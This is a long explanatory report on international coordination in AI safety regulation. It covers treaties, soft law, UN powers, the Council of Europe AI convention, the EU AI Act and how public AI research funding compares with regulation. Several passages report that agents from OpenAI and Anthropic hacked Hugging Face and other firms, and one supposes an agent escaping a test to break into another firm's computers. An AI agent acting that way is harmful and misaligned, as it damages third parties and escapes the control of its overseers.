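# International Coordination on AI Safety Regulation: Why Common Rules Lag Behind Research Funding, and What Institutions Could Agree Them

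## What international rules are and how they come to bind

International coordination on AI safety regulation is the effort by governments to agree common rules on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It includes treaties, voluntary declarations, technical standards and the organisations that maintain them. Governments held the first in a series of summits on these risks at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Since then they have agreed much shared language but very few binding rules.

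Governments have found it much easier to fund AI research than to agree on international rules. A government can fund research from its own budget without foreign approval, but an international rule needs the consent of other governments and binds only those that give it. The United Kingdom committed $454.4 million to AI contracts in 2024 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the United States spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024.

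### Frontier AI and its risks

The rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas older systems did one job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few companies can pay that, and most are American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Chinese, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, though "notable" covers more than frontier models.

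Frontier AI is hard to define in a rule because the most advanced systems keep changing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, defines it by what systems can do, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. Such a definition stays current, but a developer may not know in advance whether a rule covers its next model.

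Misuse is the danger with the most evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their attacks. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

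Loss of control, in which AI systems would operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is a more disputed risk. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities for this, but their evidence stops before December 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. The World Internet Conference separates misuse, false information and failures in critical systems, which already do tangible harm, from catastrophic risks, whose triggers remain poorly understood.

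Smaller accidents have already affected outsiders. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. The basic case for rules shared by several governments is that an agent with internet access can do the same to a firm in any country, and that country's government may have no authority over the developer.

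### From negotiation to national law

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the procedure for making one. The High Seas Treaty, a recent agreement on marine life, has gone through every stage of that procedure and shows roughly how long it can take.

States first negotiate a treaty's text. Ackerson's *Governing the Unowned Ocean* recounts that a preparatory committee recommended that the United Nations (UN) General Assembly convene a conference on the high seas treaty, and that the conference adopted a final text on 19 June 2023. Ackerson counts over five years of negotiation, while UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) gives nearly two decades, presumably because it includes the earlier talks about whether to have a treaty. Adoption settles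 the wording but does not oblige any state to follow it.

States then sign. A signature can bind a state at once if the treaty provides for that, but large treaties usually require a further step. Until then, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires only that a signatory not act to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United Kingdom and the United States both signed the High Seas Treaty in 2023.

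A signatory consents to a treaty's obligations by ratifying it, and domestic politics can delay ratification for years. The United Kingdom has a dualist legal system, so a treaty has no force in domestic law until Parliament legislates. According to *The Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction Bill* (Ahmad, 2026), a Foreign Office official's account, ministers introduced a bill in September 2025 and, after it passed, had to make secondary legislation before the Foreign Secretary could sign the instrument of ratification and deposit it at UN headquarters in New York. The bill became law on 12 February 2026 as the UK Parliament's *Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction Act 2026* (2026), and the government announced the deposit on 10 July 2026, according to Plymouth Marine Laboratory's *PML welcomes UK ratification of the High Seas Treaty* (2026). The United Kingdom was among the first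 to sign the treaty but ratified it almost six months after it took effect. The United States has signed but not ratified.

A treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. For the High Seas Treaty, this was set to happen 120 days after the sixtieth ratification. IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025) dates the sixtieth ratification to 19 September 2025, when the treaty had 145 signatures but only 61 ratifications. The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026, 31 months after its adoption.

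Some treaties never enter into force. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) needs 35 ratifications, and the UN still listed it as not in force in July 2025.

Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, and they cannot use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It creates no duties for a state that has not consented. Ackerson counts 85 ratifications of the High Seas Treaty by January 2026, including China's, but warns that ship operators can move their business to countries outside it. This problem would be worse for an AI treaty, because if either the United States or China stayed out, many of the leading developers would answer to a government the treaty did not bind.

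After ratification, governments also carry out treaties of this kind mainly through national law. The treaties place duties on governments, which issue permits to ships or companies, inspect them and fine them. Ackerson therefore expects the High Seas Treaty's success to depend on whether countries with large fleets enforce it against their own vessels.

### Soft law, standards and laws that reach abroad

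Binding international rules usually come from treaties, which a state must legally follow once it has consented to them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, obliges its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments and companies can also influence conduct across borders in less formal ways.

Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without legal obligation. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in 1997, which no state has to ratify. The content of such texts can later become binding. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a statement of aspirations that states later wrote into a binding covenant with its own modest institutions. In AI,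 the Paris Call of November 2026 is soft law, unlike the Council of Europe's convention, which is a treaty.

Technical standards are detailed specifications, usually from a specialist body, that organisations adopt by choice unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 14001, for example, sets out how a company should run an environmental management system. Many standards spread because each user gains from doing what the others do, an incentive that a declaration of principles often lacks.

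A domestic law can also change behaviour abroad without an agreement between governments. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, lists export controls as one example, along with the "Brussels Effect" and the "California Effect", in which the rules of a large market spill over into other places. In the classic example, foreign carmakers had to meet California's limits on car exhaust to sell there. The European Union (EU) can now test how far its AI law reaches in the same way. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents as the first trial of that law, and Stanciuc reports possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. This approach is faster than a treaty, but other governments have no say in the rules, and a company can in principle leave the market.

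### What the United Nations can and cannot do

The UN has no parliament that could pass an AI law for the world. Under the United Nations Charter, each member has one vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss nearly any subject and recommend action. Decisions on important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and other decisions need a simple majority. The Assembly also approves the UN's budget and can create subsidiary bodies. It could therefore set up and pay for a panel on AI over a powerful state's objections, but it could not make that state regulate a company.

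The Security Council can impose obligations on all UN members, because they have agreed to carry out its decisions. It may order economic sanctions or the use of force once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A substantive decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The two countries with most of the frontier developers each hold a veto, so the Council cannot impose an AI rule that either of them opposes.

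Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a conference that negotiates a treaty adopts the text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences work by consensus, which means that a text passes if no delegation formally objects. Delegations have a practical reason to prefer this, because a state that loses a vote can decline to ratify. But consensus also lets a few governments block a text that the others support. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty this way in March 2013, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later. The treaty still bound only the states that went on to join it.

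### Obligation, precision and delegation

People often use "binding" to mean strict, or assume that a binding rule comes with an enforcer. Abbott and colleagues separate three properties that can vary independently. Obligation is whether a rule legally binds. Precision is how clearly it sets out the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority states give to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Their classification, slightly simplified, puts some familiar agreements in these places:

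| Agreement | Binding | Precise | Authority of an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | Yes | Yes | High |
| Early European competition rules | Yes | No | High |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | Yes | No | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | No | Yes | Moderate |
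| Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe (1975) | No | Yes | Low |

The 1985 ozone convention bound its parties mostly to general commitments. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves detailed rules to later agreements or national law. The Montreal Protocol added detailed rules two years later. A general duty can also stay vague. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline and no number of weapons. Abbott and colleagues observe that some provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully judge whether a state has complied. They think governments choose this deliberately more often than they draft poorly.

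Non-binding texts can also be precise. The states that wrote the Helsinki Final Act specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty, yet its wording is fairly precise. *International AI Institutions* describes informal norms as less strictly specified than hard law. This is generally true, but Agenda 21 and most technical standards are exceptions.

Legally binding treaties vary in how strongly they oblige their parties. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The UN climate convention requires action on greenhouse gases only after each state has considered its own priorities and circumstances. An AI treaty with clauses like these would be binding but might constrain its parties very little.

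Whether vagueness favours governments depends on who interprets the rule. If no court or agency does so, the states that a vague rule governs usually decide for themselves what it means. When a court or agency does interpret the rule, vague wording gives that body power, as it did when the European Court and the Commission built a detailed body of competition law from a few broad articles. *The Concept of International Delegation* likewise argues that precise rules can be a sign that states have delegated little. In 1998, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime in the charter of the International Criminal Court to limit the court's discretion.

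Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often choose a softer mix of the three properties even when a harder one is available. A softer rule does not necessarily have less effect, because obedience is a separate matter from legal form. Obedience depends partly on verification, the methods by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, and partly on what people would have done anyway. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. A sign telling them to drive slowly will bring them down to 40, but a speed limit of 55 will not change their speed.

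## How far research funding has run ahead of common rules

Arguments that research funding has run ahead of common rules usually compare national research budgets with international rules. That comparison mixes two differences, between national and international action and between funding and regulation. Governments might regulate less readily than they spend even at home, or they might do less of everything when foreign governments have to agree. The table separates these two possibilities, as of early December 2026.

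| | Funding AI research and computing | Regulating AI |
|---|---|---|
| National | The United States budgeted about $4.2 billion for AI research in 2025. The United Kingdom, Canada and China also pay for research, computing or AI companies. | Japan, South Korea and Italy have passed AI laws. The US Congress has passed no frontier AI law. |
| International | European governments pool billions of euros for computing and are starting a joint laboratory. Little shared money exists elsewhere. | The EU has a binding AI Act. Elsewhere governments have agreed mostly soft law. |

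The table lists the EU as international, though it fits neither row neatly. Its 27 members are separate states, but it has its own budget and can pass laws that bind them all.

### Research grants

The United States publishes unusually detailed figures. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress, estimates $2,357 million for dedicated AI research in the 2025 budget year and another $1,834 million for AI work inside other computing programmes, for a total of about $4.2 billion. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, account for almost a third of the total, so much of the money probably pays for applying AI to medicine rather than building more capable general-purpose models.

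About $855 million of the total belongs to the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. The remaining $3.3 billion matches the figure for non-defence AI research that year in *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Other ways of counting give different totals. Stanford HAI finds about $5.9 billion in federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements for 2024, while the agencies reported $3.9 billion for that budget year. Stanford HAI searches individual award records and counts what the government pays after AI first appears in an award, whereas the agencies classify their own research programmes. The American total is therefore uncertain, with the higher figure about 50% above the lower, and comparisons with other countries add further uncertainty.

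The United States also funds research less readily than these totals suggest. The National Security Commission on AI, a body of experts that Congress set up, recommended in 2021 that funding for non-defence AI research reach $16 billion a year by 2025 and $32 billion by 2026. In 2025, funding was about a fifth of the target. For 2026, the president requested only $2.8 billion for all federal AI research, a third less than the year before.

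Congress does not have to follow such requests. The president asked for $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026, for all fields of science, and Congress approved $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. But researchers may not receive the money Congress approves. Scientific American reported that lawmakers questioned the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants from the foundation.

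Announcements are harder still to compare with annual spending. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, had no defined budget when the president launched it in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) later promised that sum from more than 15 agencies but gave no period for spending it. The contributions include datasets and the use of research facilities as well as grants, and some projects concern weapons. According to Skinner, the Department of War expects to commit over $200 million in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. Some of the promised money may also have come from older programmes. AIP describes a related request of $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and quantum computing at the Department of Energy, to be taken from funds Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects.

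### Military budgets

Planned military spending is far larger than civilian research budgets. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* requests $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", a category broader than AI, as part of $350 billion that would come from outside the annual spending bills. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* puts the request for AI and a joint command network at $58.5 billion, of which $46 billion would pay for an "AI arsenal" over several years. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a request for nearly $30 billion for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some money more than once. They are also requests to Congress,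 mainly for equipment and infrastructure.

Contract figures can also exaggerate military spending when they report potential value, the most that the government could pay if it used every contract in full. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, or 98.9% of the federal total. Brookings gives a potential value of $4.3 billion for the department in 2024, while Stanford HAI's records imply that it committed only about $600 million to AI contracts and similar agreements that year. The two sources may not cover identical contracts, but a sevenfold difference is a good reason to leave potential value out of any total for research.

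### Computing in Europe

European governments already share the cost of supercomputers through EuroHPC JU, a joint body of the European Commission, 38 states and private members. Three EU programmes provide €4.1 billion of its budget, and national governments match the EU's contributions. Some of the computers serve other sciences as well as AI.

The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would be much larger computing centres. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026, at a headline cost of €30 billion. About €10 billion would come from the EU and its members, and the remaining €20 billion from private investors (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026). Four medium sites would each need at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, and three large ones at least 100,000 each (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*,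 2026).

Only a small part of the public money was committed at the launch. Open Future counts about €1 billion from the EU. Matching money from member states would bring that to roughly €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure. The rest of the public money depends on an EU budget that member states have yet to agree. The public share is also a guarantee to buy computing time from the companies that run the centres, so it is more like a large advance order than a research grant.

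Eighteen member states signed an agreement to buy this computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Some had not arranged their share of the money by the autumn. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved one of the two bidding deadlines to 4 February 2027 so that all members could finish their budget procedures. So European governments have agreed on the project but have not yet secured most of the public money for it.

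The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is closer to ordinary research. Seven governments (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched it with the Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes an open, non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million in initial funding over five years.

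The governments' main contribution would be 100 million hours a year, for five years, on publicly owned graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. This equals about 11,400 chips running all year without a break, or some 15% of the smallest permitted gigafactory. That is a lot for academic researchers but little for a company training frontier models. The participating countries are still planning this support, and the laboratory's legal body still needs approval. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

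### The United Kingdom, Canada and China

The earlier figure of $454.4 million for British AI contracts in 2024 comes from Stanford HAI's records of what public bodies buy, which is mostly not research. Many of those contracts state only the maximum a body may spend over several years. Grants, the main way to pay for university research, are missing because European countries do not publish them in a consistent form. Stanford HAI therefore presents American and European spending separately. The £750 million the government promised in June 2025 for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh is a better sign of British support for computing, although scientists will use the machine for much more than AI.

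Canada's federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion over five years for computing and C$50 million for an AI safety institute. These were multi-year plans, so the sums are not comparable with the annual American research total.

China does not publish a single total for public AI research that matches the American one. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) values the country's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025, but this measures the size of the industry, not state spending on it. A state-backed AI investment fund began in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. It buys stakes in companies and can earn the money back, so it is a poor comparison for research grants. China clearly supports AI on a large scale, but these figures do not show whether it spends more or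 less on research than the United States.

### Money for safety testing

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have much smaller budgets than research programmes. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists CAISI's funding as $11.0 million, which would rise to $28.0 million under the president's 2027 request. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work for 2026, with up to $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. Kratsios told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

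The American government spends at least about a hundred times as much on AI research as on CAISI, its main body for testing advanced models. Federal AI research funding of $4,191 million is about 381 times CAISI's $11.0 million, but the years do not match exactly, because the research total is for 2025 and CAISI's figure is the level before the 2027 request. Using the lower research request for 2026 and the higher CAISI request for 2027 reduces the ratio to about 100 to 1.

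This ratio compares two activities at the national level, so the difficulty of agreeing with foreign governments cannot explain it. The $4.2 billion includes work on the security and reliability of AI, so the ratio does not compare research that makes AI more capable with research that makes it safer. It does not measure regulation either, since CAISI tests models and develops standards but cannot forbid a release. There is no reason to expect the two sums to be equal, because testing a few dozen models should cost less than supporting AI research across medicine, energy and defence. The ratio does suggest that money is not the main obstacle to more testing, because doubling CAISI's budget would cost less than 0.3% of what the government spends on AI research.

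The United Kingdom committed more money from the start, announcing £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, with £15 million from a group that included Canada's institute and several companies. The project is one of the few cases in which governments have pooled money for safety research, but it is far smaller than EFAI.

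Comparable budgets for the UN's AI bodies are hard to find. The scientific panel that the General Assembly created in August 2025 assesses existing research and does not fund laboratories, so its costs should be modest. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, might eventually fund shared research, but Xinhua's report of its founding mentioned no budget.

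### Private investment

Private AI investment far exceeds any of these civilian research budgets. Tech Jack Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a summary of Stanford HAI's figures, puts it at $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, including $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The American figure is 68 times the federal research total for that year. The Chinese figure is less informative because it excludes state-backed funds, which supply much of the money for the country's technology companies.

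Investment differs from research spending because an investor's money may pay for computing, salaries or advertising, and some of it remains unspent for years. CSIS argues that governments typically pay for early ideas and shared tools, while companies provide the scale needed to train the largest models. A government that cut its research grants would therefore hurt universities long before it slowed the leading AI companies, which get most of their money elsewhere. Regulation applies directly to those companies, so a comparison based only on public budgets understates how far AI development has run ahead of common rules.

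### Regulation at home

Governments have done more to regulate AI nationally than to agree international rules, though unevenly. Stanford HAI notes that Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed AI laws. These laws differ greatly in strictness. Japan's mainly promotes research and use, and has no penalties for companies.

Stanford HAI counted 58 AI-related regulations issued by US federal agencies in 2025, compared with one in 2016. The count overstates how strictly the United States regulates AI, because it includes measures that speed up the building of data centres, promote American AI exports and support AI education. President Trump also revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to report on their advanced models. Because Biden had imposed that duty without Congress, Trump could remove it without Congress too.

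Congress has studied AI at length without passing a law on frontier models. Stanford HAI counts 18 witnesses at its AI hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry supplied 37% of witnesses in the most recent Congress, up from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%. Companies are an obvious source of technical knowledge about frontier AI, but they also have the most to lose from strict rules.

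By early December 2026 members had put forward three major proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The differences between them are large:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
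- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which matter because states have acted while Congress has not. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But Colorado postponed the main duties in its AI law to mid-2026, and Texas removed most obligations on private companies from its AI bill before passing it.

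The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and tied some federal funding to states avoiding conflicting laws. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety. Americans therefore disagree about which level of government should regulate AI, even though they share a constitution and a court system that can settle the matter.

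### Where the gap lies

Even at the national level, regulating AI is harder than funding AI research, at least in the United States. Congress approves money for AI research every year, even when the president requests less, but has not agreed on a frontier AI law. The difference is smaller in countries that have passed such laws, and the EU has both funded research and passed a law.

Whether governments act alone or together also matters. Outside Europe, governments have pooled little money for AI research, even though a shared laboratory would not require any of them to restrict its own companies. If common rules lagged only because governments dislike regulating, international research funding should have grown much faster than it has.

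Most of the entries in the international row depend on counting the EU as international. Moving it to the national row would remove the AI Act, the gigafactories and most of the shared computing, leaving little besides soft law, small research funds and new organisations with unclear budgets. The EU's members had given it a budget and the power to make laws before frontier AI became a political issue. They could use both for AI without creating a new institution, while governments in the rest of the world would have to create one first.

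No single number can measure the gap, because money and rules have no common unit. A treaty may cost a few million dollars to negotiate and still change how every frontier developer works, while a research budget of billions may change very little outside universities. Rules also tend to last longer, since Congress has to renew research budgets every year, whereas a law or treaty normally stays in force until someone repeals it or withdraws. Opponents therefore have more reason to fight a rule than a grant, which may partly explain why governments find funding easier to approve.

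## What states have agreed so far, from treaty to declaration

The EU's AI Act appears to be the only set of common AI rules that bound more than one state in early December 2026. The Council of Europe has written a treaty on AI, but too few signatories have ratified it for it to take effect. The founding treaty of the World AI Cooperation Organization mainly sets up the institution. Nearly everything else that states have agreed on is not legally binding.

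The table sorts the main agreements by the three properties that Abbott and colleagues separate. The ratings are approximate.

| Agreement | Binding | Precise | Authority of an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, in 27 states | Fairly | High |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Not yet in force | No | Low |
| OECD principles (2019) | No | No | Low |
| Hiroshima code of conduct for developers (2023) | No | Partly | Low |
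| Declarations from four AI summits (2023 to 2026) | No | No | None |
| Seoul commitments by companies (2024) | No | Partly | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | No | No | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | In a few places | None |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI treaty is evidence that international bodies can write binding AI law, though so far only on paper. One committee began studying the idea in 2019, and another drafted the text from 2022. The Council of Europe lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries among the non-members that took part, but not China. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

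The treaty from the Council of Europe (2024) is a framework convention, so its duties are general. It requires each party to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to use. Governments must protect privacy and equality, for example. They must also ensure that people can get enough information to challenge a system's decisions if it could significantly affect their rights. Governments must have measures to identify and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium, but it could meet that duty by deciding that none do.

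The convention does not mention frontier AI. Its risk rules arguably cover an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, since such a weapon would threaten human rights. But the convention sets no capability threshold, meaning a level of AI ability at which agreed duties, such as outside testing, begin to apply. Two governments could therefore treat the same new model very differently and both claim to comply.

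The treaty is weaker for companies than for governments. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party may apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. The database has no declaration from the United States, which could still choose other measures if it ratified. The choice matters for frontier AI because private companies build nearly all of it.

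Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion could be a serious gap, because developers often discover a new model's abilities when they test it before release. The convention might still cover an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another firm's computers, but each government would decide that for itself.

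No outside body can force a party to comply with the convention. The parties will meet in a conference that can recommend how to interpret the text. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Parties that disagree about what the convention means must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave with three to four months' notice.

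The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU became the first to ratify on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

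In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Because the convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, it could not have been in force in early December, even if four more signatories had ratified in the meantime. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland, so the threshold could be met if a few of them ratify.

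The High Seas Treaty had sixty ratifications 27 months after its adoption, whereas the AI convention had one after 29 months. The comparison is slightly unfair, since far fewer states can join the AI convention and the EU's ratification covers 27 governments. Still, the convention needs only four more signatories to ratify it for it to take effect, and its light duties have evidently not been enough to make ratification a priority.

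### How 27 states passed a binding law

The EU passed its AI law under powers it already had. The first article of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives improving the internal market as a purpose, and this largely determined how governments could vote.

Article 114 of the EU's treaty lets the Union pass laws for its single market without unanimity. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites this article. A proposal needs support from at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and from a majority in the European Parliament. A government that loses the vote must still apply the law, whereas under most treaties it could decline to ratify.

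The negotiations were still slow. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, dates the first full draft to April 2021, the political compromise to December 2023 and the final law to June 2024. The negotiators disagreed about the Act's scope and enforcement. France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for general-purpose models late in the talks. All 27 governments eventually backed the compromise, perhaps partly because none could have blocked it alone.

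The EU also has a court that can enforce its rules. A regulation such as the AI Act applies in every member state without a separate national law. If a government ignores it, the Commission can take that government to the Court of Justice, which can fine it. Companies can ask the same court to overturn the Commission's decisions. Governments therefore had good reason to expect that other member states would follow the rules too.

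The single market gave EU governments a motive to agree. Separate national AI laws would have made it harder for a company to sell one product across Europe, so even governments that wanted little regulation could gain from a common law. The market also makes the rules hard to avoid. A state could leave the Council of Europe convention and lose little else, but it would have to leave the EU to escape the AI Act. Foreign developers would have to give up European customers to escape it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes that the Commission's powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

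### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced models to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and reduce its "systemic risks". The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that grow stronger at each step. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first demand documents, such as technical descriptions and summaries of training data. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.

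The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. If a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them binding. This power may be more useful than fines, because it could change a company's conduct without years of litigation.

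The European Commission has been cautious about using these powers. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice" and the formal powers as a fallback when talks are not sufficient. The AI Office may lack the staff to do otherwise. Christoph describes its team for the most advanced models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The AI Act may also limit what the Office can do about the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the companies could argue that some of this conduct is exempt.

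The duty to reduce systemic risks is also fairly vague. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet it, so the EU is using soft law to make its binding law more precise. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta had not signed by May 2026, but the duty in the Act still applies to it. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

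Governments can soften a binding law after passing it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the July amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and kept the August start date for the powers over general-purpose models.

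### Principles and summits, 2019 to 2026

Governments outside the EU have worked mostly through declarations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019. Under these principles, AI should be transparent, secure and accountable, but each government decides what this requires. Although the principles are not binding, they have shaped binding law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both define an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD's revised definition from 2023, which therefore helps determine which products the AI Act covers.

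The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code sets out more specific steps for companies than the OECD principles do, including testing models before and after release, reporting on their limits and protecting them from theft. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common set of questions about the code. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but the companies are describing their own practices.

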